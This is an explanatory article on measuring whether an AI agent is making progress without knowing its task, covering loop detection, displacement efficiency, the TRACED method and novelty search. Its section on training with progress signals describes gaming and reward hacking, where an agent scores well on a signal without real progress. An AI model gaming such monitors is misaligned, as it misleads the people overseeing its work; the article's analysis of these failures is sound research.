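# Measuring an agent's progress without knowing the structure of its task

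## What counts as progress when the task is unknown

A progress signal is a number or an alarm, computed from the record of what an agent did and saw, that should rise when the agent is advancing, whatever its task. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as a robot in a warehouse, a program playing a video game, or a language model that edits files and runs commands. Agents can stay busy for hours without making progress. The people who run them want to notice this early, but they often have no score, no list of the steps that lead to the goal, and no description of the goal that a program can check. Researchers have tried many substitutes, from the distance an agent has covered to a language model's own estimate of how the work is going.

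### A coding agent at work

Suppose a language model agent has to fix a date-handling bug in a software project. It can search the project, open and change files, and run the tests. The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what can happen next, including the contents of every file, the installed packages and any process running in the background. The agent never sees the whole state. After each action it gets an *observation*, the part of the state returned to it, such as forty lines of a file or the output of one test. A *run* (papers usually write "trajectory") is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at the job. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied 120 runs of three bug-fixing agents and split each step into the model's written thought, its action and the result.

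An agent is in a *loop* when it repeats actions that return it to a situation it was already in and bring nothing new, such as running a failing test, reading the error, and running the test again without changing the code. A *stall* is any stretch without progress, whether or not anything repeats. For example, an agent that opens one irrelevant file after another has stalled without looping.

*Productive repetition* looks like a loop but advances the task. To read a long file, for example, an agent may have to call the same tool thirty times, each time a page further on. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness counts only calls with identical arguments as repeats, so a read at a new place in the file ends the streak. A harness is the software around a language model that supplies its context, runs its tools and determines whether it continues. Productive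 repetition and loops are easy to confuse. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant and found unproductive cycles in only 57. A detector that looked for unusually frequent calls missed 32 of those and raised 525 false alarms.

### Why anyone would leave the task out

The obvious way to measure progress is to use the task. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for training agents, breaks a task's acceptance test into *K* yes-or-no checks on the environment, and defines progress in state *s* as the fraction that pass:

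$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K} C_m(s)$$

where $C_m(s)$ is 1 if check *m* passes and 0 if it fails. Reading a file leaves this number where it was, a correct change raises it, and a wrong change can lower it again. Another definition, in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), makes a step's progress the amount by which it increases the likelihood of eventual success. Both are good definitions, and neither means anything until somebody has fixed what success is.

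Fixing it takes work for every new task. *AgentBoard* (2024), a test suite for language-model agents, labels subgoals by hand and rewrites about 5% of the problems so that each goal has a single sequence of subgoals. *AgentQuest* (2024) relies on milestones that people annotate or that code computes separately for each benchmark. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) logs when a coding agent first opens or edits a file that the correct repair changes. This requires a correct repair to compare against, which a benchmark includes but a company with a new bug doesn't have.

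That leaves *task success*, whether the run achieved its goal. It can be measured only at the end, too late to correct the run, and it doesn't show how the run went. Shu and colleagues show two agents that both count as successes on the same programming task, although one took 10 steps with no failed action and the other took 49 steps with repeated failures and recoveries.

Progress signals are also hard to test because there is no agreed measure to check them against. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) states that progress has no objective ground truth in tasks with only a final verdict, so it compares estimates from runs that later succeeded with those from runs that later failed. A signal can pass that test by measuring how hard the task is instead of how much progress the agent has made.

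### Five runs on a grid

The differences between signals are easier to see in a toy world, a 5×5 grid with (0,0) in the bottom left corner and (4,4) in the top right. The first coordinate increases to the right and the second increases upwards. Five agents start at (0,0) and take eight steps each.

| Run | What the agent does | Where it ends | A plausible task it advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Moves four cells right, then four up | (4,4) | Reaching the far corner |
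| Oscillator | Alternates between (0,0) and (1,0) | (0,0) | None |
| Fetcher | Walks to (4,0), picks up a key on arrival, walks back | (0,0), holding the key | Opening the locked door at (0,0) |
| Sweeper | Snakes through the 3×3 block in the corner, entering each cell once | (2,2) | Searching or cleaning the block |
| Screen-watcher | Stays at (0,0) and presses a button that shows a new random image each time | (0,0) | None |

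Only Fetcher's world has the key and the door, and only Screen-watcher's has the button and the screen. Picking up the key takes no extra step. At the start, Fetcher could not open the door. By the end of its run it still has not opened it, but it could do so on the ninth step.

Fetcher also shows why the state is more than a position. It stands in the cell (3,0) twice, once without the key and once with it. These are different states because different things can happen next. Someone who sees only the coordinates gets the same observation both times, and sees Fetcher finish at (0,0), just as Oscillator does.

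### No signal is right for every task

Whether Direct or Oscillator has made more progress depends on the task. If the task is to carry a parcel to the far corner, Direct has finished and Oscillator has not begun. If the task is to patrol the first two cells, Oscillator has patrolled correctly for eight steps, while Direct left the area on its second step. A signal that depends only on the run gives the same scores whatever the task is. Scoring Direct higher is wrong for the patrol, scoring Oscillator higher is wrong for the parcel, and a tie is wrong for both. The same argument applies to any two different runs, since one can always define a task that only one of them satisfies.

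There is a related formal result in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by numerical reward. A *reward function* specifies a task by giving a number to each action in each state. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier result that any *policy*, or rule for picking actions, is optimal under some reward function, so whether a behaviour is a waste of time depends on the task.

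The measurer can't work out the task from the agent's behaviour alone and then judge the run by it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns goals into actions, well or badly. Its first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Oscillator's eight steps could therefore be those of a competent guard or a hopeless courier. To choose between them, the measurer has to assume something about the agent's competence.

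The same dependence appears in work on robots. According to *ProgressCompass* (2026), progress within a step can be determined from camera images only if they are combined with a description of the step that specifies the object, where it comes from, where it goes and what counts as finished.

It is fair to object that nobody deploys an agent to pace between two cells, and that real tasks are a small and orderly subset of the tasks one can write down. Progress signals rely on this. The argument rules out a signal that is right for every task, but not one that is right for most tasks of some kind. Each signal therefore depends on an assumption about what progress usually looks like. Measuring how far an agent ends up from its start assumes that useful work leads away from the start, which holds for Direct but not for Fetcher. Rewarding new observations assumes that they come with advancement,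 but Screen-watcher gets them without advancing.

Assumptions about what counts as progress can be specific to one kind of task. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for cutting the cost of coding agents, has a language model judge whether an agent is stuck. The model's instructions list "changing failures, narrowing the problem, exploring new hypotheses" as signs of real progress. A programmer would agree, but for an agent that books flights, a series of changing failures is probably a bad sign.

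A long stretch of reading is a weak sign that a coding agent will fail. Shu and colleagues searched 2,500 coding runs for stretches of at least ten consecutive searches or file reads with no edit or test between them. They found such stretches in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. The stretches appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% of runs on hard ones, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap between failed and successful runs. Reading may be most of the work when nobody knows where the bug is, though a long stretch of it is wasted if the bug is a typo on a known line.

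A task-free quantity can be valuable without being right for every task. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) studied agents that learn a set of skills without any reward. They proved that this set does not contain the best policy for every possible reward function. They also proved that, under an assumption about how the agent adapts later, it is the best starting point when an adversary picks the reward function. The skills are therefore good preparation for an unknown task, but this is a weaker result than a measure of progress on that task.

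### What an exact repeat proves

In one situation the record of a run does settle the matter, with no assumption about the task. Let $x_t$ stand for the complete situation after *t* steps, meaning the state of the environment together with everything in the agent's memory. Suppose the system is *closed*, so that nothing outside $x_t$ affects what happens next, and *deterministic*, so that the same situation always has the same successor. Then there is a fixed function *F* with

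$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t).$$

Suppose the situation at step *i* recurs at a later step *j*, so that $x_i = x_j$. Applying *F* to both sides gives $x_{i+1} = x_{j+1}$, applying it again gives $x_{i+2} = x_{j+2}$, and so on. From step *i* onwards, the system repeats the same *j* − *i* steps forever and never enters a new situation. If the agent has not reached its goal by step *j*, it never will, whatever the goal is.

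An Oscillator with no memory and a fixed rule (at (0,0) go right, at (1,0) go left) meets these conditions, so its return to (0,0) after two steps proves that it will loop forever. If it also has a private step counter and an instruction to head upwards after the eighth step, its return no longer proves this. The recorded positions are the same as before, but the counter differs at every step, so the complete situation never recurs.

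The idea works well in practice for ordinary software. *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt* (Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool for programs that have frozen. Jolt takes a snapshot of the registers and memory that the program wrote during one pass through a loop and compares it with the previous pass's snapshot. If the two match, the program is in an infinite loop, and the user can have Jolt jump past it. Jolt detected seven of eight known infinite loops in five programs, each in under a second.

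Jolt missed a loop in indent, a program that tidies the layout of source code. Each pass of the loop added a null character to an output buffer, so no two snapshots were the same, though the loop was doing nothing useful. One of the seven loops Jolt did detect, in the search program grep, kept printing, which advanced counters inside a system library. Jolt could recognise that loop only by ignoring the counters. This is safe as long as the program never reads them, but even here someone had to decide which part of the state matters.

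### Why the proof seldom reaches language models

A language-model agent is more like indent than like the other seven. The harness appends each action and its result to the model's context, the text the model reads before choosing its next action, so the complete situation changes even when the agent repeats an action. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) formalises this by treating the context as the state. It shows that a model with a limited context window is a Markov chain, a system whose next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. While the window is filling up, each state is one token (a word or piece of a word) longer than the last, so none can recur. Once the window is full, each new token displaces the oldest one, and states can repeat. Some harnesses have the model summarise the oldest part of the conversation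 before the window fills, in which case the situation can recur only if the summary comes out word for word the same.

Randomness is another reason a repeated state doesn't prove that an agent will keep looping. A model that has filled its context window with copies of a single token is in the same state after each further copy. But it picks the next token at random, and there is always some probability of a different one, so it may repeat the loop or leave it.

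Setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero switches sampling off, so the model always takes the most likely token. A typical hosted model is still not deterministic for its user. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using it, and batch size changes the order in which the chips add rounded numbers, which can change the result. Other people's traffic is therefore an input, and the system is not closed. When the company made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same, though the model ran somewhat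 slower.

The environment has hidden parts too. Suppose the coding agent checks a build server on three consecutive turns, and each time the server reports that the build is still running. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines an agent as stuck when it calls the same tool with the same arguments for three consecutive turns, so this agent counts as stuck even though the server has been compiling the whole time.

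Repetition is evidence of failure for the three agents Bouzenia and Pradel studied, though its strength varies. They labelled pairs of consecutive actions and counted a pair as repetition if the second action did the same thing again with no new effect. For RepairAgent, repetition made up 5.3% of pairs in successful runs and 11.3% in failed ones. The figures were 0% and 7.3% for AutoCodeRover, and 0.5% and 1.3% for OpenHands. However, each agent had only about ten successful runs.

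The halting problem, which often comes up here, is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program. His proof applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with finite memory must either stop or repeat a state, so in principle one can run it until one of these happens, but the number of possible states for a machine with just a million on-off switches is about 300,000 digits long. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related question by scanning the code of agent projects for feedback paths that nothing effectively bounds.

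Even a perfect answer to the halting problem would not show whether an agent is making progress, because it would only tell us whether the agent will stop. Most runs stop because someone has set a limit, such as 40 rounds for RepairAgent or 100 for OpenHands. An agent can also stop without having done anything, while a web server is supposed to keep running.

### Watching an agent and training it

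A progress signal can be used to monitor an agent or to train it, and its errors do much more harm in training. Someone monitoring an agent computes the signal from a run the agent would have produced anyway, so an error means missing a stall or interrupting a healthy run. Training on the signal changes what the agent does next time by making high-scoring behaviour more common. That includes *gaming*, which means scoring well on the signal without making the progress it stands for, whether by design or by accident. Gaming that starts as a rare accident can therefore become frequent during training.

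Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but is rewarded only for the attic. If it switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its reward rises but the house is left dirtier. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act randomly, every pair is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Restricting the set of policies can remove the problem, so the theorem does not rule out every use of an imperfect signal. It does mean that if a signal agrees well with task success in runs from an agent that never trained on it, this is weak evidence about what training on it would produce.

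Some uses fall in between. An operator who starts twenty runs and keeps the one with the highest score doesn't train anything, but still selects for behavior that raises the score without being progress. If the signal counts new images and one of the runs is Screen-watcher, the operator keeps that run.

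## Net displacement compared with distance travelled

An agent that is getting somewhere often ends up far from its starting point, relative to the ground it has covered. *Displacement efficiency* puts a number on this by dividing the distance between the start and end of a run by the distance travelled:

$$\frac{D}{L}=\frac{\lVert p_T-p_0\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t-p_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Here $p_t$ is the agent's position after step *t*, and the double bars stand for length. *D* is the net displacement and *L* is the path length. A straight line scores 1, and a path that ends where it began scores 0, however long it is. The calculation needs only the recorded positions.

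Biologists who track animals call this ratio the straightness index. *Tortuosity Entropy* (2013) credits it to Batschelet (1981). Renault, Rantier and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of dispersal capacities during range expansion*, used it alongside several other measures to study a beetle invading the sub-Antarctic Kerguelen Islands. They released beetles one at a time on a bare beach, followed each for up to 35 minutes and traced its path in the sand, recording 48 complete paths. Beetles from the edge of the invasion walked further and changed direction less than those from the founding population. Distance from the starting point is a reasonable proxy for success when an animal is spreading into new territory.

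### Why a wandering agent scores lower the longer it wanders

In *Animal trajectory analysis with trajr*, McLean reports Benhamou's (2004) view that the index reliably measures the efficiency of a directed walk but does not apply to random walks. An animal on a directed walk keeps to a compass heading, with a new error around it at each step, whereas an animal on a random walk has no heading.

A short calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose each step $u_t$ has length 1 and points in a random direction, independently of all the others. The average squared displacement after *T* steps is

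$$\mathbb{E}[D^2]=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert u_t\rVert^2\big]+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}[u_i\cdot u_j]=T+0.$$

Each of the *T* terms in the first sum equals 1. The terms in the second sum average zero, because any step is as likely to point against another step as along with it. A typical displacement is therefore √*T*, while the path length is exactly *T*, so the ratio is about 1/√*T*. The ratio falls from 0.1 after 100 steps to 0.01 after 10,000, although the walker behaves the same way throughout.

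The table compares this walker with two others. One keeps a compass heading and strays from it by about 26 degrees at each step. The other makes errors of the same size but has no compass, so it takes its last direction as its new heading and its errors accumulate. The figures are typical (root-mean-square) values of *D/L*.

| Walker | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Has a compass | 0.90 | 0.90 |
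| Follows its last direction | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Picks a new direction each time | 0.10 | 0.01 |

An alarm set to go off below 0.2 will typically sound after about 25 steps for the walker that picks a new direction each time, and after about 465 for the one that follows its last direction. Nothing has changed at that moment in either case. The operator also doesn't know beforehand whether the agent has a heading, since that is roughly what they are trying to find out.

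The operator can get round this by comparing only runs of the same length, or by looking at how displacement grows, since doubling the length of a run doubles *D* for a directed walk but multiplies it by only about 1.4 for a random one. Another option is to measure how much the path winds, using turning angles and step lengths. radiatR's *track metrics*, a guide to tracking software, gives such a measure and warns that net displacement is unreliable for searches that end near their start.

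Computing the index over short windows also helps. Bai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Physical crowding truncates intrinsic Lévy-like motility into caste-specific movement regimes*, filmed termites in dishes 9 centimetres wide for 51 minutes. A termite in such a dish can never be more than 9 centimetres from its start, while its path keeps getting longer, so over the whole film even a brisk walker would score close to 0. The researchers instead computed the index over five-second windows and averaged the results. Termites walked much less directly in a crowd of 1,000 than alone, and a simulation suggested that collisions were enough to explain the difference. A low score can therefore come from obstacles in the environment rather than confusion in the walker. A coding agent could likewise score low because its package server keeps failing.

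### The choice of step and of distance

The ratio also depends on how often someone records the agent's position. Recording less often leaves *D* alone but shortens *L*, because the recorded path cuts corners. If the measurer keeps only every *k*-th position of a random walk, the path consists of *T/k* segments, each about √*k* long, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{D}{L}\approx\frac{\sqrt{T}}{(T/k)\sqrt{k}}=\sqrt{\frac{k}{T}}.$$

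A random walk of 100 steps scores about 0.1 if every position is recorded, 0.2 if every fourth position is recorded, and 0.5 if every twenty-fifth is. It scores 1 if only the first and last positions are recorded.

This problem is familiar in animal tracking. *Robustness of movement models* (2015) lists distance travelled, apparent speed and how much a path winds among the quantities that change with the sampling rate. According to *Scale dependence in hidden Markov models for animal movement* (2025), dividing each step by its duration doesn't solve the problem, because it still assumes that the animal moved in a straight line between recorded points. McLean says there are no clear guidelines for choosing a step length. A language-model agent's run can be divided into steps in at least three natural ways, by token, tool call or whole turn, and the same run can score differently with each.

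The measurer also has to choose how to define distance. The table gives the scores of the five grid runs, first with distance counted in grid steps and then with straight-line distance.

| Run | *D* in grid steps | *L* | *D/L* in grid steps | *D/L* with straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Sweeper | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Oscillator | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetcher | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
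| Screen-watcher | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Using straight-line distance lowers Direct's score by almost a third, although no route across the grid takes fewer steps. Sweeper scores half as much as Direct, although it covers its block without a wasted move. The score also depends on how often positions are recorded. If only every second position is recorded, Oscillator appears never to leave (0,0), and its score becomes undefined, like Screen-watcher's.

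Fetcher ties with Oscillator because the measurement covers only position. If the state also includes the key, and picking it up counts as one unit of distance, Fetcher ends 1 unit from its start after travelling 9, which raises its score to just 1/9. For Fetcher to reach Sweeper's 0.5, picking up the key would have to count for 8 units, as much as the whole walk. Nothing in the record of the run justifies choosing 8 over 1. The key deserves a large weight because there is a locked door, so setting that weight requires knowledge of the task.

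Fetcher would score well under some definitions of distance. If the distance between two states is the smallest number of actions that leads from one to the other, Fetcher scores 1, because no agent can be back at (0,0) with the key in fewer than eight steps. But computing this distance requires a map of what every action does in every state, which is easy to make for a 5×5 grid but infeasible for a software project.

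### Measuring movement in text

A language-model agent has no location on a map, so researchers define its position with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together. Once each message or draft has an embedding, a run becomes a path through a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the same formula applies.

The choice between two reasonable embeddings can reverse a result. Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, followed the writing of 412 people over at least five years each, and had three language models write documents matched to theirs in topic and length. They then calculated a path length by adding up how far each author's yearly average moved from one year to the next. With an embedding meant to capture meaning, the human's writing moved further than the matched model's for 75% to 85%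 of authors, depending on the model. With an embedding built from word frequencies, the human's writing moved further for only 20% to 33%.

Embedding spaces can also be bounded, like the termites' dish. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, which puts all texts on the surface of a sphere, where no two points are more than 2 apart. Displacement then can't exceed 2, however long the path grows. The ratio of displacement to path length will therefore fall towards 0 for any agent that keeps producing varied text, whether or not the text is useful.

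*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) uses embeddings of this kind to sort repeated rewriting into three regimes. A model receives a sentence and an instruction, and its output becomes the next input. Tacheny measures each sentence's similarity to the previous one and to the first one, and looks for *clusters*. A cluster is a series of consecutive rounds in which each sentence has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the previous one and stays close to a common centre, with at most two violations in a row. A loop is contractive if it settles in one cluster, oscillatory if it alternates between several, and exploratory if it never settles.

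The experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model, one starting sentence about music bringing people together, and two instructions, each applied for 50 rounds. The first instruction was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its meaning. Successive sentences had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original settled near 0.75. With the distance limit at its middle setting, the method found two clusters, with the move from one to the other around round 20. The second instruction was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea. Similarity between successive sentences mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and the method found no clusters at any setting. Tacheny classed this loop as exploratory.

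The sentences themselves suggest otherwise. From round 33 to round 38, the model alternates between stating that reality is objective and that it is subjective. From round 39 to the end, it mostly alternates between order and chaos. Tacheny's appendix describes this as an oscillation between opposing philosophical positions, but the method cannot classify it that way, because a cluster requires successive sentences to resemble each other and a loop that flips every round never produces that resemblance. The model moves back and forth like Oscillator, but in larger steps. Comparing each sentence with the one two rounds earlier would probably reveal the pattern.

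Displacement efficiency would do better on this loop. Successive embeddings were about 1.0 apart, so the path length was about 50. Net displacement on the unit sphere cannot exceed 2, so the score could be at most about 2/50, or 0.04. But the same limit applies to any path of this length, so fifty useful paragraphs on fifty different subjects would score just as low.

The regimes don't correspond to progress either. The fluency loop kept swapping "powerful" for "potent" until round 50, long after the sentence had stopped needing work. Some systems stop when drafts stop changing because the work may be finished, but the agent may instead be stuck.

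### TRACED

The fullest attempt to link displacement with success concerns a language model's written reasoning. At each token, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, from which it computes the next token. In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce TRACED, a method that treats the sequence of hidden states as a path and measures its displacement and curvature.

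Let $z_t$ be the position after token *t*, and $v_t = z_t - z_{t-1}$ the step that led there. For a chain of *T* tokens, the displacement score is

$$M=\frac{1}{T}\lVert z_T-z_0\rVert.$$

With $a_t = v_{t+1}-v_t$ as the change from one step to the next, the curvature at token *t* is

$$\kappa_t=\frac{\sqrt{\lVert v_t\rVert^2\lVert a_t\rVert^2-(v_t\cdot a_t)^2}}{\lVert v_t\rVert^3+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The average of $\kappa_t$ along the chain is *K*. It is 0 for a straight path and rises with sharp turns. It is also 0 for an exact reversal, because $a_t$ then lies along the same line as $v_t$ and the two terms under the root cancel. On the grid, Oscillator would have a curvature of 0, while Direct would score higher for turning its one corner. Exact reversals are unlikely among hidden states with thousands of dimensions, but the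 case shows that curvature can't replace displacement as a detector of going back and forth.

TRACED fits one bell-shaped distribution to the values of *M* and *K* in chains that reached correct answers and another to those in chains that didn't. It then judges a new chain by which distribution makes its values more likely. Jiang and colleagues tested this on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used six benchmarks, which covered school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), applying theorems (TheoremQA), graduate-level science (GPQA), social situations (Social IQA) and the morals of fables. They generated ten chains per question and used different questions for fitting and testing.

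The table shows AUROC for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct chain gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The "confidence" column gives the AUROC for the best of three scores based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The "probe" column gives it for the better of two classifiers that the researchers trained directly on hidden states.

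| Benchmark | Confidence | Probe | Displacement alone | TRACED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fables | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GPQA | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| MATH | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Social IQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| TheoremQA | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Displacement alone predicts whether an answer is right better than the model's confidence does on all six benchmarks, and better than curvature alone does in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The full method has the highest AUROC in 21 of the 24, although in 11 of those it leads the best alternative by less than 0.01. Two features of the method make it harder to say how much of displacement's predictive power comes from measuring progress.

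One is that *M* is not displacement efficiency. It divides by the number of tokens and not by the length of the path, so that

$$M=\frac{D}{T}=\frac{D}{L}\times\frac{L}{T}.$$

A chain can therefore score well by moving straight or by taking long steps. If a chain wanders at random, *M* shrinks as 1/√*T*, so longer chains score lower. Hard questions may well produce chains that are both longer and more often wrong, in which case token count alone would predict some of the errors. Jiang and colleagues compare TRACED with seven other methods, none of which uses length alone. They find that AUROC hardly varies with difficulty (0.775 on easy questions, 0.748 on medium and 0.766 on hard ones for the DeepSeek model), but they define difficulty by the number of steps in the reference solution, which doesn't control for how much the model wrote.

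The paper's best response to the concern about length is a log-log plot of net displacement against chain length. A straight path would give a slope of 1 and a random walk a slope of 0.5. Correct chains gave about 0.82 and incorrect ones about 0.53, which suggests that the two groups differ in how they move and not only in length. Even so, at a slope of 0.82, a correct chain ten times as long has a value of *M* about a third lower.

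The other feature is that TRACED measures displacement in a space built with the help of known answers. The position of a hidden state $h_t$ is

$$z_t=B^{\top}G^{1/2}h_t.$$

The matrix *G* weights each part of the hidden state by its effect on the model's choice of words, which needs no labels. *B* picks out eight directions using chains labelled correct or incorrect. Jiang and colleagues compute how much each chain's steps vary in every direction, then average the results separately for correct and incorrect chains. They rescale the incorrect average to the same overall size as the correct one, subtract it, and keep the eight directions with the largest remainder. Displacement in this space is movement in the directions where the steps of correct chains vary relatively more. A new kind of task has no marked answers from which to find those directions.

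The labels contribute less than one might expect. For the DeepSeek model, removing *B* lowers the area under the precision-recall curve, a related measure of accuracy, from 0.661 to 0.624 on GPQA and from 0.828 to 0.813 on GSM8K. But the two bell-shaped distributions still come from marked answers, and performance keeps improving until there are about 400 of them. The distributions also shift between subjects, since science questions produce smaller displacements than stories do. TRACED is evidence that displacement can track correctness once it has been calibrated on similar problems, but it isn't a task-free measure of progress.

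### Steady drift and necessary returns

An agent that drifts steadily off its subject gets a high displacement score. Suppose the agent fixing the date-handling bug notices an outdated package while reading the failing test. It upgrades the package, reads the release notes and starts rewriting the documentation to match. If each message is further from the bug report than the last, the path through embedding space is nearly straight. A better agent might read the test, open the file, go back to the test, edit the file and run the test again. Its messages keep returning to the same few subjects, so its score is low.

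Computing the score from the project's files instead of the agent's messages doesn't help. Suppose the distance between two versions of the project is the number of lines that differ. An agent adds 50 lines that print intermediate values, finds the fault, removes those lines and corrects one other. It has travelled 101 units and ended 1 unit from its start, so its score is 1/101, or about 0.01. An agent that deletes the entire project with one command scores 1, because its net displacement equals the distance it travelled.

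Animals also often benefit from returning to a place they have left. *Quantifying animal movement for caching foragers* describes cougars that hide their prey, go elsewhere to rest and come back to feed, which makes their paths look winding even though they are eating well. Biologists can avoid some of these errors when they know where an animal is going. For example, *Non-visual homing and the current status of navigation in scorpions* divides the straight-line distance home by the length of the scorpion's route back, but this requires knowing where home is.

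When a model reasons, it often goes back to check its work. Jiang and colleagues sorted tokens into three states by the words the model was inclined to write: reflection ("wait", "recheck"), exploration ("alternatively", "however") and certainty ("therefore", "so"). Curvature was highest when a chain went from exploration back to reflection, and displacement was highest when it went from exploration to certainty. Correct chains also returned to reflection, though less often than incorrect ones, with a probability of 0.25 against 0.37. A model can also write "therefore" before a false conclusion, and the researchers note that displacement may fail to detect a model that moves confidently in the wrong direction.

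Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, are more cautious about judging reasoning by the shape of its path. They studied small models that work through school mathematics problems in six hidden steps without writing any words. In the standard version of one method, CODI, each step mostly pointed against the one before it. They treat this as a fact about geometry, not about the quality of the reasoning, because good reasoning may branch or revise. They also point out that a model whose steps shrink may be settling on a wrong answer.

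Displacement is also hard to use for monitoring a run because it does not always rise steadily as the model makes progress. Jiang and colleagues found that in correct solutions to mathematics problems, displacement often stayed flat during intermediate calculations and then jumped when the model solved part of the problem. On questions about stories and social situations, it rose smoothly. Stopping a run whenever displacement goes flat would therefore interrupt some calculations that were about to succeed.

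## Novelty, surprise and learning progress

On the grid, Sweeper's displacement efficiency is half of Direct's, although neither agent enters the same cell twice. A novelty signal would be the same for both, because each finds something new at every step. Researchers have measured novelty by how much an observation differs from earlier ones, by how rarely it has occurred, and by how badly a model predicted it. They mostly use these measures as *intrinsic rewards*, which are training rewards that depend on the agent's own experience and not on the task. Most of the evidence therefore concerns what agents achieve after training on a measure, and there is less on whether a high score distinguishes a productive run from a stalled one.

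### Distance from earlier behaviour

Novelty search is a way of evolving robot controllers without an objective, which Lehman and Stanley set out in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of controllers, scores each one, and breeds altered copies of those that score best. The score normally measures how close the robot came to its goal. In novelty search, it measures how different the robot's behaviour was from behaviours that have already appeared:

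$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here *x* describes the new behaviour, and $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the *k* behaviours most similar to it in the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. A behaviour enters the archive if its score exceeds a threshold. Without the archive, the search could return to old behaviours and score them as new.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. The simulated robot could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal, and *x* was the position where it finished. They compared novelty search with two versions of the same algorithm, one that scored robots by their final distance from the goal and one that scored them at random. The table shows how many searches produced a robot that reached the goal.

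| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, a robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. Scoring robots by their closeness to the goal favours those that drive into a dead end and stay there. Novelty search stops rewarding a dead end once several robots have finished in it. Even in the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for scoring by closeness.

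Removing two outer walls let robots drive off into empty space, where almost any change of heading leads to a new final position. Robots could then score well without learning anything about the maze. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) makes the general point that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". Searches can also fail in a walled maze if it is too intricate. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), the number of successful searches fell from 49 and 48 in the medium and hard mazes to 39 and 24 in two harder ones. A coding agent with a command line is much like a robot in the maze with missing walls, because it can keep creating new files indefinitely.

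Novelty search also needs someone to decide which features of a behaviour matter. Lehman and Stanley used each robot's final position because the task was to reach a place. Recording 200 positions along the route instead made no significant difference, but describing each robot only by its distance from the goal cut the successes in the hard maze to 11 of 40, because robots at opposite ends of the maze could then have the same description.

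The size of the archive can matter too. All 40 searches solved the hard maze with an archive of just 250 behaviours, but *BR-NS* (2021) warns that when a behaviour takes many numbers to describe, a search with too small an archive can cycle.

These results show that collecting varied behaviours can be a good way to find a solution, but not that a novel behaviour is itself progress. A robot that finishes in an unexplored corner can score as high for novelty as one that finishes at the goal, so Lehman and Stanley had to check separately whether each robot had reached it.

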